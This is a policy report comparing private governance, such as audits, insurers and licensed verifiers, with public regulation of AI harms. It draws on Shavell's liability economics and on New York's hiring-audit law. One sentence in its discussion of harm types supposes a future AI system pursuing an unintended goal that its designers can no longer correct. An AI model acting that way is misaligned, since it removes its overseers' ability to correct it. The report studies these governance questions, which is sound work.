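# Private governance of AI for near-term harms and public regulation for catastrophic risks

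## What is being compared, and who holds which view?

Governments pass and enforce laws on artificial intelligence, companies write safety policies, standards bodies publish standards, and insurers attach conditions to the cover they sell. Policy writers disagree about how to divide the work among them. One proposal divides it by the kind of harm. Private bodies would handle harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring decisions or unsafe advice from chatbots, while binding public law would address the risk of catastrophe.

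Private governance is rule-setting, checking and enforcement by bodies other than governments, with or without government oversight. Dean Ball, an American policy writer and one of the main advocates of private governance for AI, defines it in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* as all governing outside formal governments. His examples include families, financial markets and the internet. He says it need not mean government by industry, since a private body can bring in people from outside the companies it oversees. Self-regulation is the narrower case in which companies, alone or as an industry, write and police their own rules.

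Public regulation means legally binding rules that a government makes and enforces, so they are also called top-down rules. A government can act before harm occurs (ex ante), through licences and compulsory tests, or afterwards (ex post), through fines and lawsuits. In the United States, both the federal government and the states regulate. Federal law can displace state law (preemption), unless Congress writes a "floor" that lets stricter state laws stand.

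### From company policy to compulsory audit

Private governance ranges from arrangements with no state involvement to ones required by statute. Hemphill and Longstreet use a similar spectrum in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, from private autonomy to public involvement.

Under a company policy, a developer writes down which tests it will run and what it will do about the results, then judges for itself whether it has complied. An industry standard, such as the international standard ISO 42001 for managing AI inside an organisation, applies to several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), coordinates risk management among its members. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Forum, but the Forum has no statutory authority,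 compulsory membership or government oversight.

In third-party certification, an outside body audits a company's systems or safety practices against a stated standard and certifies whether they meet it. A few small outside organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, already test frontier models. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that these organisations depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

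An insurer can in effect set rules for its clients by charging more, or refusing cover, unless they take certain precautions. The state's part is indirect, in that companies buy liability cover because a court might make them pay. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is responsible for a harm. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers.) The market is still young. LawAI lists several start-ups that compete to offer AI cover or help price it, while CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of AI exclusions and a lack of the loss data that insurers need to set prices.

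In what Hadfield calls a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, for instance on child safety or biological risk, and licenses several private bodies that compete to secure it. AI proposals usually call these bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. Developers often join voluntarily in return for a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that meets the stated standard. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, offers less protection. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a completed audit is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

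Finally, the law can require a company to hire a private auditor. Another Californian statute, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Classifying such schemes as private governance or public regulation is partly a matter of preference, because private organizations carry out checks that the law requires.

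### How strict is strict?

A rule's place on that spectrum is a poor guide to how strongly it is enforced. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, separates the strength of monitoring and enforcement from the choice between private leadership and shared control, though he expects the two to be linked in practice. American export controls on AI chips are federal law, yet Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes the agency that enforces them as underfunded and reliant on outdated computer systems. Private bodies can also have real power. FINRA, a non-profit organisation, regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

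Private governance is stringent only if someone outside the company checks it, has enough access to do so properly, can impose consequences, and publishes the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what this would require for frontier developers.

Outside checks are worth little if the checker depends on the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period when staff move between auditing and industry. They also want research into other ways of paying for audits. Payment matters because under most current proposals the developer would choose and pay its own verifier, a flaw that AI Frontiers objects to.

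They ask for access to model internals, training processes and governance records, for interviews with staff, and for audits to cover systems that a company uses only internally. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so no developer is subject to the strictest private checks that experts can describe.

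Sanctions would come partly from an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. A finding would lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer held.

Verifiers need licences, access to proprietary systems, authority to compel disclosure and the power to withdraw a certificate. Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that a scheme with all of these reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries instead of replacing it. This seems right at least for sanctions, because if a certifier has no legal backing, a company that does not need its certificate can carry on after losing it. The state therefore has a role in the stricter schemes, and the dispute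 is over who decides how much risk is acceptable and whether a company may decline to take part.

### Present or future, ordinary or catastrophic

The proposal to split the work is often described in terms of time, with present harms on one side and long-term risks on the other. This conflates timing with severity. Near-term harms are caused by AI systems already in use, while long-term risks would come mainly from later, more capable systems. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and perhaps irreversible harm, such as mass casualties, which could happen this year or in 2040. This report calls all less severe harms ordinary, but they can still be serious. For example, plaintiffs are already suing AI developers over self-harm that chatbots allegedly encouraged.

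Harms can be present or future, and ordinary or catastrophic, and all four combinations occur. Biased hiring software is a present, ordinary harm. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) describe in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* how Amazon's hiring algorithm marked women down because the company had mostly hired men. An example of a future, ordinary harm is Ball's scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The volume might overwhelm the police, but each fraud is a familiar crime with a loss that a court can measure. A future catastrophe could come from a far more capable system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend and can no longer correct.

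An attack on critical infrastructure using an existing AI model would be both a present harm and a catastrophic one. Developers now report dangerous cyber and biological capabilities in current models, so this combination is less hypothetical than it was a few years ago. In 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most capable public model yet, the US government ordered the company to cut off access on national security grounds, as Hadfield recounts in the Washington Examiner. Anthropic disputed that the technique in question was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same, but both sides were arguing about existing models.

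Severity has to be the dividing line, because dividing risks by date would leave a risk like this one to private bodies simply because the model is already on sale, and hardly anyone who favours the split wants that. But severity does not divide risks sharply. Tokson and colleagues warn that AI may displace huge numbers of workers in the medium term. That loss would be too large to call ordinary, but it would not be a catastrophe in the sense of mass death. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, also sees a practical difficulty, which is that no clear line separates today's commercial models from later ones that might need checking before release, so an agency can recognise the dangerous models only by examining the others too.

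### The claim and its rivals

In the strongest version of the claim, ordinary harms are frequent and limited, so private bodies can learn from them and revise their rules faster than a legislature can. These bodies must be independent of the companies they check, have real access to them, and be able to impose sanctions and publish findings. The courts remain available when something goes wrong. But catastrophic risks, whether near or distant, cannot be managed by learning from accidents. A company that caused a catastrophe would probably be unable to pay for the harm (it would be "judgment-proof"), so liability would not fully deter it. Kolt (2024) adds that AI developers do not bear the cost of harm spread across a whole society, so they have limited reason to install adequate safeguards. On this view, a government should decide in advance how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and no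 company should be able to opt out.

Hadfield comes closest to saying this in print. She would let companies opt in to verification for "everyday but serious risks" and make it compulsory for catastrophic ones. Private verifiers would do the work in both cases, but the government would take charge of the standard for catastrophic risks.

Four positions cover most of the debate:

- Private rules for present harms and public rules for catastrophe: besides Hadfield, Leicht could accept a private system for AI as a consumer technology, provided that government keeps a strong and narrow mandate over whatever goes beyond it.
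- Private bodies for the frontier and existing law for ordinary harms: Ball would have government-authorised private bodies certify frontier developers that opt in, and would leave most illegal uses of AI to enforcement after the fact.
- Public regulation for both: Tokson and colleagues want regulatory oversight at every major stage from design to deployment, on the ground that present and future risks strengthen the same case.
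- Private governance first for everything, until the right rules are known: Ball argued for this in his earlier Hyperdimensional essay, and Hemphill and Longstreet would have governments let industries define their own best practices.

Stout fits none of these well, since he prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and little general oversight of AI systems. Not all the companies argue for private control, either. OpenAI states in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* that society should settle how to manage frontier risks through representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a frontier policy team. He wrote both the essay and the 2025 paper before that.

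Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that private governance should go first because "we do not currently know how to govern AI." Nobody can formally evaluate how safe or reliable a system is. People agree that humans should stay "in the loop" but have little idea what that means in practice. AI may also change the best size and structure of companies, and of the agencies that would regulate them. Ball infers that the first rules will probably be wrong, so whoever writes them must be able to change them quickly. Governments are bad at this, and he thinks this is partly for good reason. A state can seize property and imprison people, so its citizens need its rules to be predictable, and it would be unwise to let officials rewrite them in real time. A private body has no such powers, so it can experiment more safely. Once the experiments have shown what works, government can write the results into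 law or just supervise the private bodies.

He argues that private governance should play at least as large a role as law "for now", under transparency rules and government oversight. He concedes that trusting the AI field to help govern itself is a risk.

Ball compares current AI policy to colonists on a spacecraft to Mars who debate environmental permits before they have worked out how to produce food and water. A reader replied beneath the essay that the comparison works only because neglecting the permits would not kill anybody. If an industrialist were about to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water supply, permits would quickly become a priority. Some proposed AI rules resemble the permits and others exist to keep people alive, but Ball treats them alike.

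The objection is a good one. Ignorance is a fair reason to try out several rules for what a chatbot may tell a customer, because a bad rule there does limited damage before someone replaces it, but it is a much weaker reason when a single failed experiment could do irreversible harm. That doesn't mean governments know what to require. Hadfield, who wants compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, says in the same Washington Examiner article that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that researchers can test a model at length without knowing when they have done enough to call it safe.

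## Why might private rules suit ordinary harms but not catastrophes?

Governments can make companies careful by dictating precautions in advance, and courts can do so by making companies pay afterwards for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) proposes four tests for choosing between these approaches: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that existing law broadly fitted the tests, because courts dealt with most everyday accidents and regulators constrained activities that seriously threatened health or the environment.

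Much of the pressure to follow private rules for AI comes from the courts, so Shavell's work is relevant to them even though he was not writing about private governance. An insurer charges more when it expects more claims, and a safe harbour is worth having only if a company fears a lawsuit. Customers can also put pressure on a company by insisting on a certificate. If lawsuits are a weak threat and customers don't care, companies have little reason to follow a private rule, however well drafted it is.

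### When the company cannot pay

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the company's choice into a formula. The company picks the amount of spending on care, *x*, that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company's interest matches society's only if victims are certain to sue and the company can pay for all the harm.

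Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $50m a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500bn accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. It prevents an expected $250m of harm a year (0.05% of $500bn), five times what it costs. But a developer with only $20bn to lose saves an expected $10m a year (0.05% of $20bn), so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $100bn to lose.

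This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, since doing so frees it from liability altogether. If a court accepted the precaution as reasonable care, the developer would save its whole expected payment of $20m (0.1% of $20bn) instead of half of it, but it would still decline to take the precaution.

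A safe harbour has the same problem. A private certifier might require the precaution and offer complete immunity from lawsuits in return. If the immunity is worth $20m a year to the developer and the precaution costs $50m, the developer has no reason to join unless the certificate brings in at least another $30m from customers or investors. Voluntary schemes that rely on legal protection are therefore weakest when the possible harm far exceeds the company's value.

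Limited assets also affect whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. Shavell describes an electric utility with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Similarly, the developer in the example would run a system that earned $100m a year and imposed $500m a year of expected harm, because it would expect to pay only $20m.

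The $100bn threshold matters because some of the companies that build frontier AI are worth more than that. A company's incentive to take care depends on how much its owners stand to lose, including the value of their shares, even if victims could never collect it. So a very large company might buy this precaution without being told to. But a company with exactly $100bn at stake would still take only a fifth of the harm into account. It would refuse an equally effective precaution that cost $60m, although society would gain from any that cost less than $250m. The judgment-proof problem is worst for smaller developers, but it affects any company that could cause more harm than it could pay for.

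### When victims do not sue

Ordinary harms can stay out of court for a different reason, which is that some victims don't claim. Suppose that 10,000 people a year each lose $20,000, perhaps through bad financial advice from a chatbot, and that a $50m precaution would halve the number of victims, preventing $100m of harm a year. If every victim would claim, the company buys the precaution because it saves $100m in compensation. If only 30% would claim, the company doesn't buy it, because the $30m it would save is less than the precaution costs.

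| | One $500bn accident, company with $20bn | 10,000 harms, all victims claim | 10,000 harms, 30% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented per year | $250m | $100m | $100m |
| Company's saving per year | $10m | $100m | $30m |
| Cost of the precaution | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Does the company buy it? | No | Yes | No |

Under a negligence rule, the company would take the precaution in the 30% case, provided that courts could identify the precaution as reasonable care, because it would then avoid all $60m of its expected payments. If fewer than a quarter of victims claimed, though, the company would decline the precaution under either rule.

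Few people harmed by AI may file claims. An applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that software made the decision, let alone that it treated other people better. According to Shavell, victims may not sue because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is widely dispersed. Private rules will therefore work best for ordinary harms that people notice, can trace to a company and find worth pursuing.

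Economists have often treated companies that escape lawsuits and companies that cannot pay damages as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for treating them separately, and the remedies do differ. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that a court can make up for missing lawsuits by dividing the damages by the chance that the company has to pay. At a 30% claim rate, each successful claimant would receive about $66,700 instead of $20,000, and the precaution would again save the company $100m. Raising the damages has no effect on a company that already cannot pay them.

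### Knowledge and running costs

Neither of the two remaining tests clearly supports the split. A company usually knows more than a regulator about its own product and the cost of making it safer. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator cannot tell companies apart, so it sets one standard for all. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies too little. This is a drawback of public rules for any kind of harm. It could be especially serious for AI catastrophes, because developers know their own models best and nobody can yet measure the risk well.

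A government can also know things that companies do not. Shavell extends his model to cases where only the regulator knows some fact about the risk, and finds that companies that underestimate the danger take even less care than their limited assets would lead them to. For example, an intelligence agency might know who is trying to build a biological weapon. Such knowledge is a good reason to involve the government in judging certain threats, but it does not mean officials know which safeguards a model needs.

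Courts incur costs only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to be paid every year. According to Shavell's survey, this can give courts a significant cost advantage when harm is unlikely. But when a company harms millions of people a little at a time, lawsuits may cost more than regulation would. If running costs were the only test, catastrophes would go to the courts and some ordinary harms to the regulator, which is the reverse of the proposal.

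In the example, the precaution is worth $200m a year after its own cost, so regulation benefits society unless regulating that one developer costs more than that. The economic case for treating catastrophes differently therefore rests mostly on companies' inability to pay, and partly on considerations that Shavell's four tests leave out.

### Customers and strangers

A company has its own reasons to protect its customers. In Shavell's survey, the strength of those reasons depends on what buyers know. If buyers can see how risky each company's product is, they pay less for the risky ones, so companies take the right precautions even without liability. If buyers know only the industry's average risk, a careful company cannot charge more, so no company takes precautions without liability. A trustworthy certificate could fix this by showing buyers which products are safer. A hospital or bank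 that buys AI software can also write its requirements into the contract.

Contracts and customer choice don't protect people who never bought the product. If an attacker used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the households without electricity would have had no contract with the developer and no chance to choose a safer one. They could not have bargained with the developer either. Shavell points out that bargaining fails when victims are numerous, do not know in advance who will injure them, or are unaware of the risk.

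Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company responsible, but the same is true of many ordinary harms. The woman in a deepfake is not a customer of the image generator, and a job applicant does not choose the employer's software. Market pressure is therefore a reason to trust private rules with only some ordinary harms, particularly those that fall on businesses with the expertise to check what they buy.

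### What experience can teach

Private bodies can revise their rules quickly, but this helps only if they can tell whether a rule works. In the ordinary example, 10,000 harms a year is about 190 a week. A precaution that halved them would cut the weekly count to about 95, while chance alone would usually move it by about 14 either way. A certifier would therefore see the difference almost at once, and a month of reports would be enough even if only 30% of the harms were reported.

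Learning the risk of rare accidents from experience takes much longer. If 3,000 independent trials pass without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of an accident is below about 0.1% per trial. If the chance were exactly 0.1%, 3,000 trials would still pass without an accident about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would take about 6,000 accident-free trials. If one trial is one developer operating for one year, ten developers would need 300 years to complete 3,000 trials, and their models would change during that time.

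A developer can have a clean safety record and still pose a serious risk. A 0.1% annual chance of a $500bn accident amounts to $500m of expected harm a year, yet a developer could run that risk for decades without an accident. A private body also couldn't tell from accident records whether its rule had cut the chance to 0.05%. Tests of what a model can do and reports of near misses provide some evidence sooner, but someone still has to judge how a test result relates to the chance of a disaster. Public regulators have the same problem, but they can require a precaution without waiting for accident records to show that it was necessary.

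Irreversible harm gives reason to doubt Ball's case for experiments, and it also limits what courts can do. A court can order a company to repay customers who lost money, but money is a poor remedy for death. Shavell notes that courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so awards for children and the elderly are low and deter too little. He suggests adding fines. After a catastrophe that killed millions, there might be nobody to compensate and no functioning company to fine. A mistaken statute can also be hard to undo, which matters in deciding whether to legislate now or wait, but it usually leaves in place the institutions that could correct it.

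### Will developers discipline themselves?

This reasoning applies to a chemical company as much as to an AI developer. But Kolt's article on "algorithmic black swans", extreme harms from AI that are hard to foresee, argues that the AI market has the same faults to an unusual degree. His example is a tool that writes code with security holes. The programmer who uses the tool bears a little of the loss, but most of it falls on people who later use the finished software. They would struggle to hold the tool's developer responsible, because the programmer should have checked the code. Each of them may also lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even if their combined losses are huge. Kolt adds that in some cases no single company or insurer could pay for the damage.

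The code tool combines both failures in the table, since most victims do not sue and the company could not pay if they did. It also shows that severity is hard to judge one case at a time, because a harm can look ordinary to each victim but be enormous in total. A private body that handles complaints one by one might never notice the total.

Kolt thinks competition makes things worse because a company that delays a product to make it safer may lose its lead to a less careful rival. His evidence that developers neglect safety is weaker than his explanation of why they might. He cites a count that found about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety, but that is a poor measure of what companies spend on it. He wants governments to try several regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail together, rather than rely on a single powerful regulator. He also wants them to keep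 experimenting and to give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. Private bodies could be part of this approach.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar view of the incentives through a theoretical model of the transition to artificial general intelligence. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of checking the result falls more slowly because checking takes human time. Companies can then profit from deploying AI agents that nobody has properly checked, keeping the gains while the risk spreads through the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu also warn against using AI to check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots, and a private verifier that relied on automated checks to save money would have this problem. But they want to strengthen liability to cover extreme risks, rather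 than give up on it.

In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Anton Leicht accepts that the threat of lawsuits would keep companies careful in a lower-stakes market, but he doubts that it would restrain the leading AI developers. They say that their products will transform the world. If they mean it, a lawsuit that takes years will not worry them much, because they expect to be far richer and more powerful by the time it ends. Leicht concludes that some dangers call for a state that can step in before the harm occurs.

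In the earlier example, suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that, by the time a court rules, the damages will be too small to matter to it. It then counts only half of any payment. In the ordinary case where every victim claims, its expected saving drops from $100m to $50m, and the precaution barely breaks even. If Leicht's argument is right, it therefore weakens private governance of ordinary harms too, at least among frontier developers. It has little bearing on a bank or an employer that uses AI and has no such expectations. The argument also favours rules that can delay a release over fines that arrive years later.

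It is unclear how far developers really think this way. Their public statements about transforming the world also attract investors and staff, so these statements are uncertain evidence of how a company's lawyers treat a lawsuit. Developers' inability to pay damages supports the claim better because it does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

Leicht also objects that private governance cannot stop a reckless company, because victims can sue only after the damage is done. This slightly overstates the problem, since a court can issue an injunction ordering the company to stop before any harm occurs. Shavell's survey describes injunctions as a kind of regulation that private parties start. But somebody outside the company would have to learn of the danger and persuade a judge in time.

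Leicht's better point is that a legislature that relies on safe harbours has a reason to leave liability law unclear. Safe harbours attract companies only while companies fear lawsuits, and they fear them more when the law is unpredictable. But insurers need liability law to be clear, as Hadfield and Freedman pointed out, so a system that depends on both safe harbours and insurers will have trouble making both work.

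### Making companies pay before the catastrophe

If a company could not pay for a catastrophe afterwards, the law might charge it for the risk beforehand. Shavell's survey considers a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer in the first example would owe $500m a year without the precaution and $250m with it. A company with $20bn can pay either sum, so it would spend $50m on the precaution to save $250m in tax. But the government has to know the odds. If it believed that the annual chance was 0.01%, it would charge a tenth of the right amount, and the precaution would save the developer only $25m, which is less than it costs.

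The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* likewise recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophic risks.

Suppose that for every $500bn accident there are 100 near misses that end up in court, and that the precaution halves those as well. The developer could pay only $20bn after a real accident, which leaves $480bn unpaid. Spreading that amount over the 100 near misses would make the developer pay $4.8bn for each. The precaution would cut the annual chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, saving the developer $240m. With the $10m it saves on the accident itself, the total is $250m, which equals the benefit to society, so the developer buys the precaution.

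This is consistent with the economic theory. Shavell thinks punitive damages generally do more harm than good, but he makes an exception for injurers who often escape liability. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a company, the company would escape most of its liability. Weil would use punitive damages to collect the missing part in cases where the company can still pay.

The proposal depends on many near misses occurring before a catastrophe. With fewer than 24 for each accident, the award in the example would exceed the developer's $20bn and the original problem would return. A catastrophe that came without warning would produce no awards at all. The court would also have to estimate how close an incident came to disaster, which takes much the same knowledge as setting the tax. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated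 that few could be much more than nine times the compensation. If a near miss did $10m of actual damage, an award of $4.8bn would be 480 times that.

Near-miss damages could still improve current incentives, because even damages set at a fraction of the right amount would make some precautions worth paying for. They can usefully supplement rules made in advance, but they are a weak substitute for them.

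### Compulsory insurance

Companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000. Seventy percent of the premium for full coverage would go towards losses this person would not otherwise bear. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, as LawAI recommends for certain uses of AI.

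In principle, compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the whole risk. Full insurance against the $500bn accident would cost the developer about $500m a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the system earned less than that, the developer would stop running it.

The effect on precautions is less certain. If the insurer can see that the developer has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium to $250m, and the developer will spend $50m to get the discount. Otherwise the premium stays the same and the precaution saves the developer nothing. Shavell therefore warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful when insurers cannot monitor them. An insurer can more easily confirm that a company has installed a physical device than find out how well it trains its staff. AI safety depends heavily on practices that are similarly hard to check, such as how thoroughly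 engineers investigate a strange test result and whether managers listen to them.

Someone also has to be able to pay $500bn. American nuclear law shows how a government might approach a liability this large. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) report that the Price-Anderson Act then required about $660m of cover for off-site damage from an accident at a commercial plant. Ordinary private insurance provided part of this, and reactor owners would pay the rest in charges after an accident. They found that raising these charges strengthens the incentive to install safety systems.

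A similar pool of AI developers might give each company an interest in the safety of the others. But there are few frontier developers to share the losses, and $660m would cover less than 0.2% of the damage from the accident in the example. Compulsory insurance can increase the sum at stake, but that sum would still be far smaller than the losses from a catastrophe.

### Insurers as private regulators

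Unlike an auditor paid by the company, an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. This incentive would work well for the 10,000 ordinary harms. If most victims claim, an insurer that covers all these harms saves nearly $100m a year by getting its clients to adopt the precaution, and it soon has enough claims to learn which clients are careless.

The limit on a policy weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes, just as limited assets weaken the developer's. Suppose an insurer covers the developer for up to $500m. The precaution saves the insurer 0.05% of that sum, or $250,000 a year. The insurer would not spend more than this on monitoring the developer, even though the precaution is worth $250m to society.

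AI also makes it harder for insurers to spread their risks, which they usually do by insuring many clients whose accidents are unrelated. A flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of clients on the same day, even if each harm is ordinary.

Insurers have so far been most willing to cover failures that they can measure. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. This is close to what people who want insurers to act as private regulators have in mind.

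Many mainstream insurers have moved the other way. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, produced optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for some of its liability policies that would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. The exclusions that CSIS described reach well beyond catastrophes, and a business could lose its cover for a chatbot that defames someone or gives a customer bad advice.

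An insurer has no reason to police a risk it has excluded, which counts against the claim that private bodies can already handle ordinary harms. Insurers may begin to cover these risks as claims accumulate and they learn to price them, which is more plausible for frequent harms than for rare ones. Until then, however, a solvent company without cover bears the whole loss, and Shavell's analysis implies that it may take more care than it would under a policy whose insurer could not monitor it.

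### A legal minimum with liability on top

In Shavell's 1983 model, liability and regulation can complement each other. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability alone is best. If the threat of paying damages is somewhat weaker, it is best to combine liability with a compulsory minimum standard. The minimum can be lower than it would be without liability, because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than it requires. If the threat is very weak, companies do only what the standard requires, and liability adds nothing.

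The developer with $20bn is near that last position, since it could pay for only 4% of the damage from the accident. A chatbot company that faces traceable $20,000 claims is near the first. The model supports using both methods for a wide range of harms in between, including large losses that would hurt a company badly without bankrupting it. It supports a gradual shift towards compulsory rules as the possible harm outgrows the company's means and as lawsuits become less likely. It gives no reason for a sharp border between ordinary harms and catastrophes, and it supports compulsory rules for some ordinary harms that rarely reach court.

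The model also makes regulation look easier than it is. Its regulator knows the average risk and how much each precaution reduces it, and every company obeys. Real regulators would have to check compliance before an accident, because a company with no money left afterwards can't pay a fine any more than it can pay damages. Shavell's survey suggests that they may need criminal penalties for the same reason.

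These points are compatible with using private verifiers for catastrophic risks, as Hadfield would, provided that companies cannot opt out of the standard and someone enforces it before harm occurs.

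## How well does private governance handle the harms AI causes now?

Some of the best evidence on private checks on AI comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Hiring is a hard test for private governance because rejected applicants can put little pressure on the vendor, either as customers or in court.

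### Five checks on one hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a program that scores job applications, and a New York hospital uses it to decide whom to interview. The program scores some groups lower than it should. Five private checks might catch this.

The vendor might first obtain a certificate under the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier examines how the vendor runs its business, including who is responsible for the program, how staff assess its risks and how they correct mistakes. The standard sets no maximum error rate or level of bias, so a certified vendor can still sell a biased program.

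A bias audit compares how often the program selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York's Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratios by race and sex but sets no minimum.

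The hospital's contract might include yearly tests, notice before the vendor changes the program, and a right to cancel. The terms the hospital asks for will depend on which mistakes cost it money. It finds out within months if the program recommends bad nurses, but it never meets any good nurses over 50 whom the program turns away, so it has little reason to bargain for them unless it fears a lawsuit.

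The hospital can monitor whom the program selects once it is running. But neither the hospital nor the vendor can check everything alone, because only the vendor knows how it built the program and only the hospital knows how its recruiters use the scores. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that often nobody collects information about what happens once a system is in use.

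Finally, an applicant may complain. City law requires the hospital to tell applicants about the program. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the hospital need not offer a human review unless another law requires one. Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

| Check | Who pays | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
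|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor | Anyone can see the certificate, but the vendor usually keeps the full report | The vendor fixes the problem or loses the certificate, and can keep selling either way |
| Bias audit | Hospital, or the vendor for its clients | The public, if the hospital posts the summary | Local Law 144 requires no change to the program |
| Contract terms | Both, through the price | Hospital and vendor | The hospital can claim damages or cancel |
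| Monitoring in use | Hospital | Hospital | The hospital decides whether to act |
| Complaint | Applicant and hospital | The parties, and any agency or court involved | The hospital may withdraw the program, or pay a fine or damages |

The complaint is the only check that gives the applicant any power, but to use it the applicant needs information that, under the other checks, mostly stays between the hospital and the vendor.

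### Who published an audit?

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as if they were applying for jobs. Five months after the law took effect, the students had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only if an employer relies on the program's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals could therefore use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each hospital decides for itself whether it needs one, and outsiders cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

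Employers have used this freedom. According to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, said many employers tell him the law doesn't cover their tool because it "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making".

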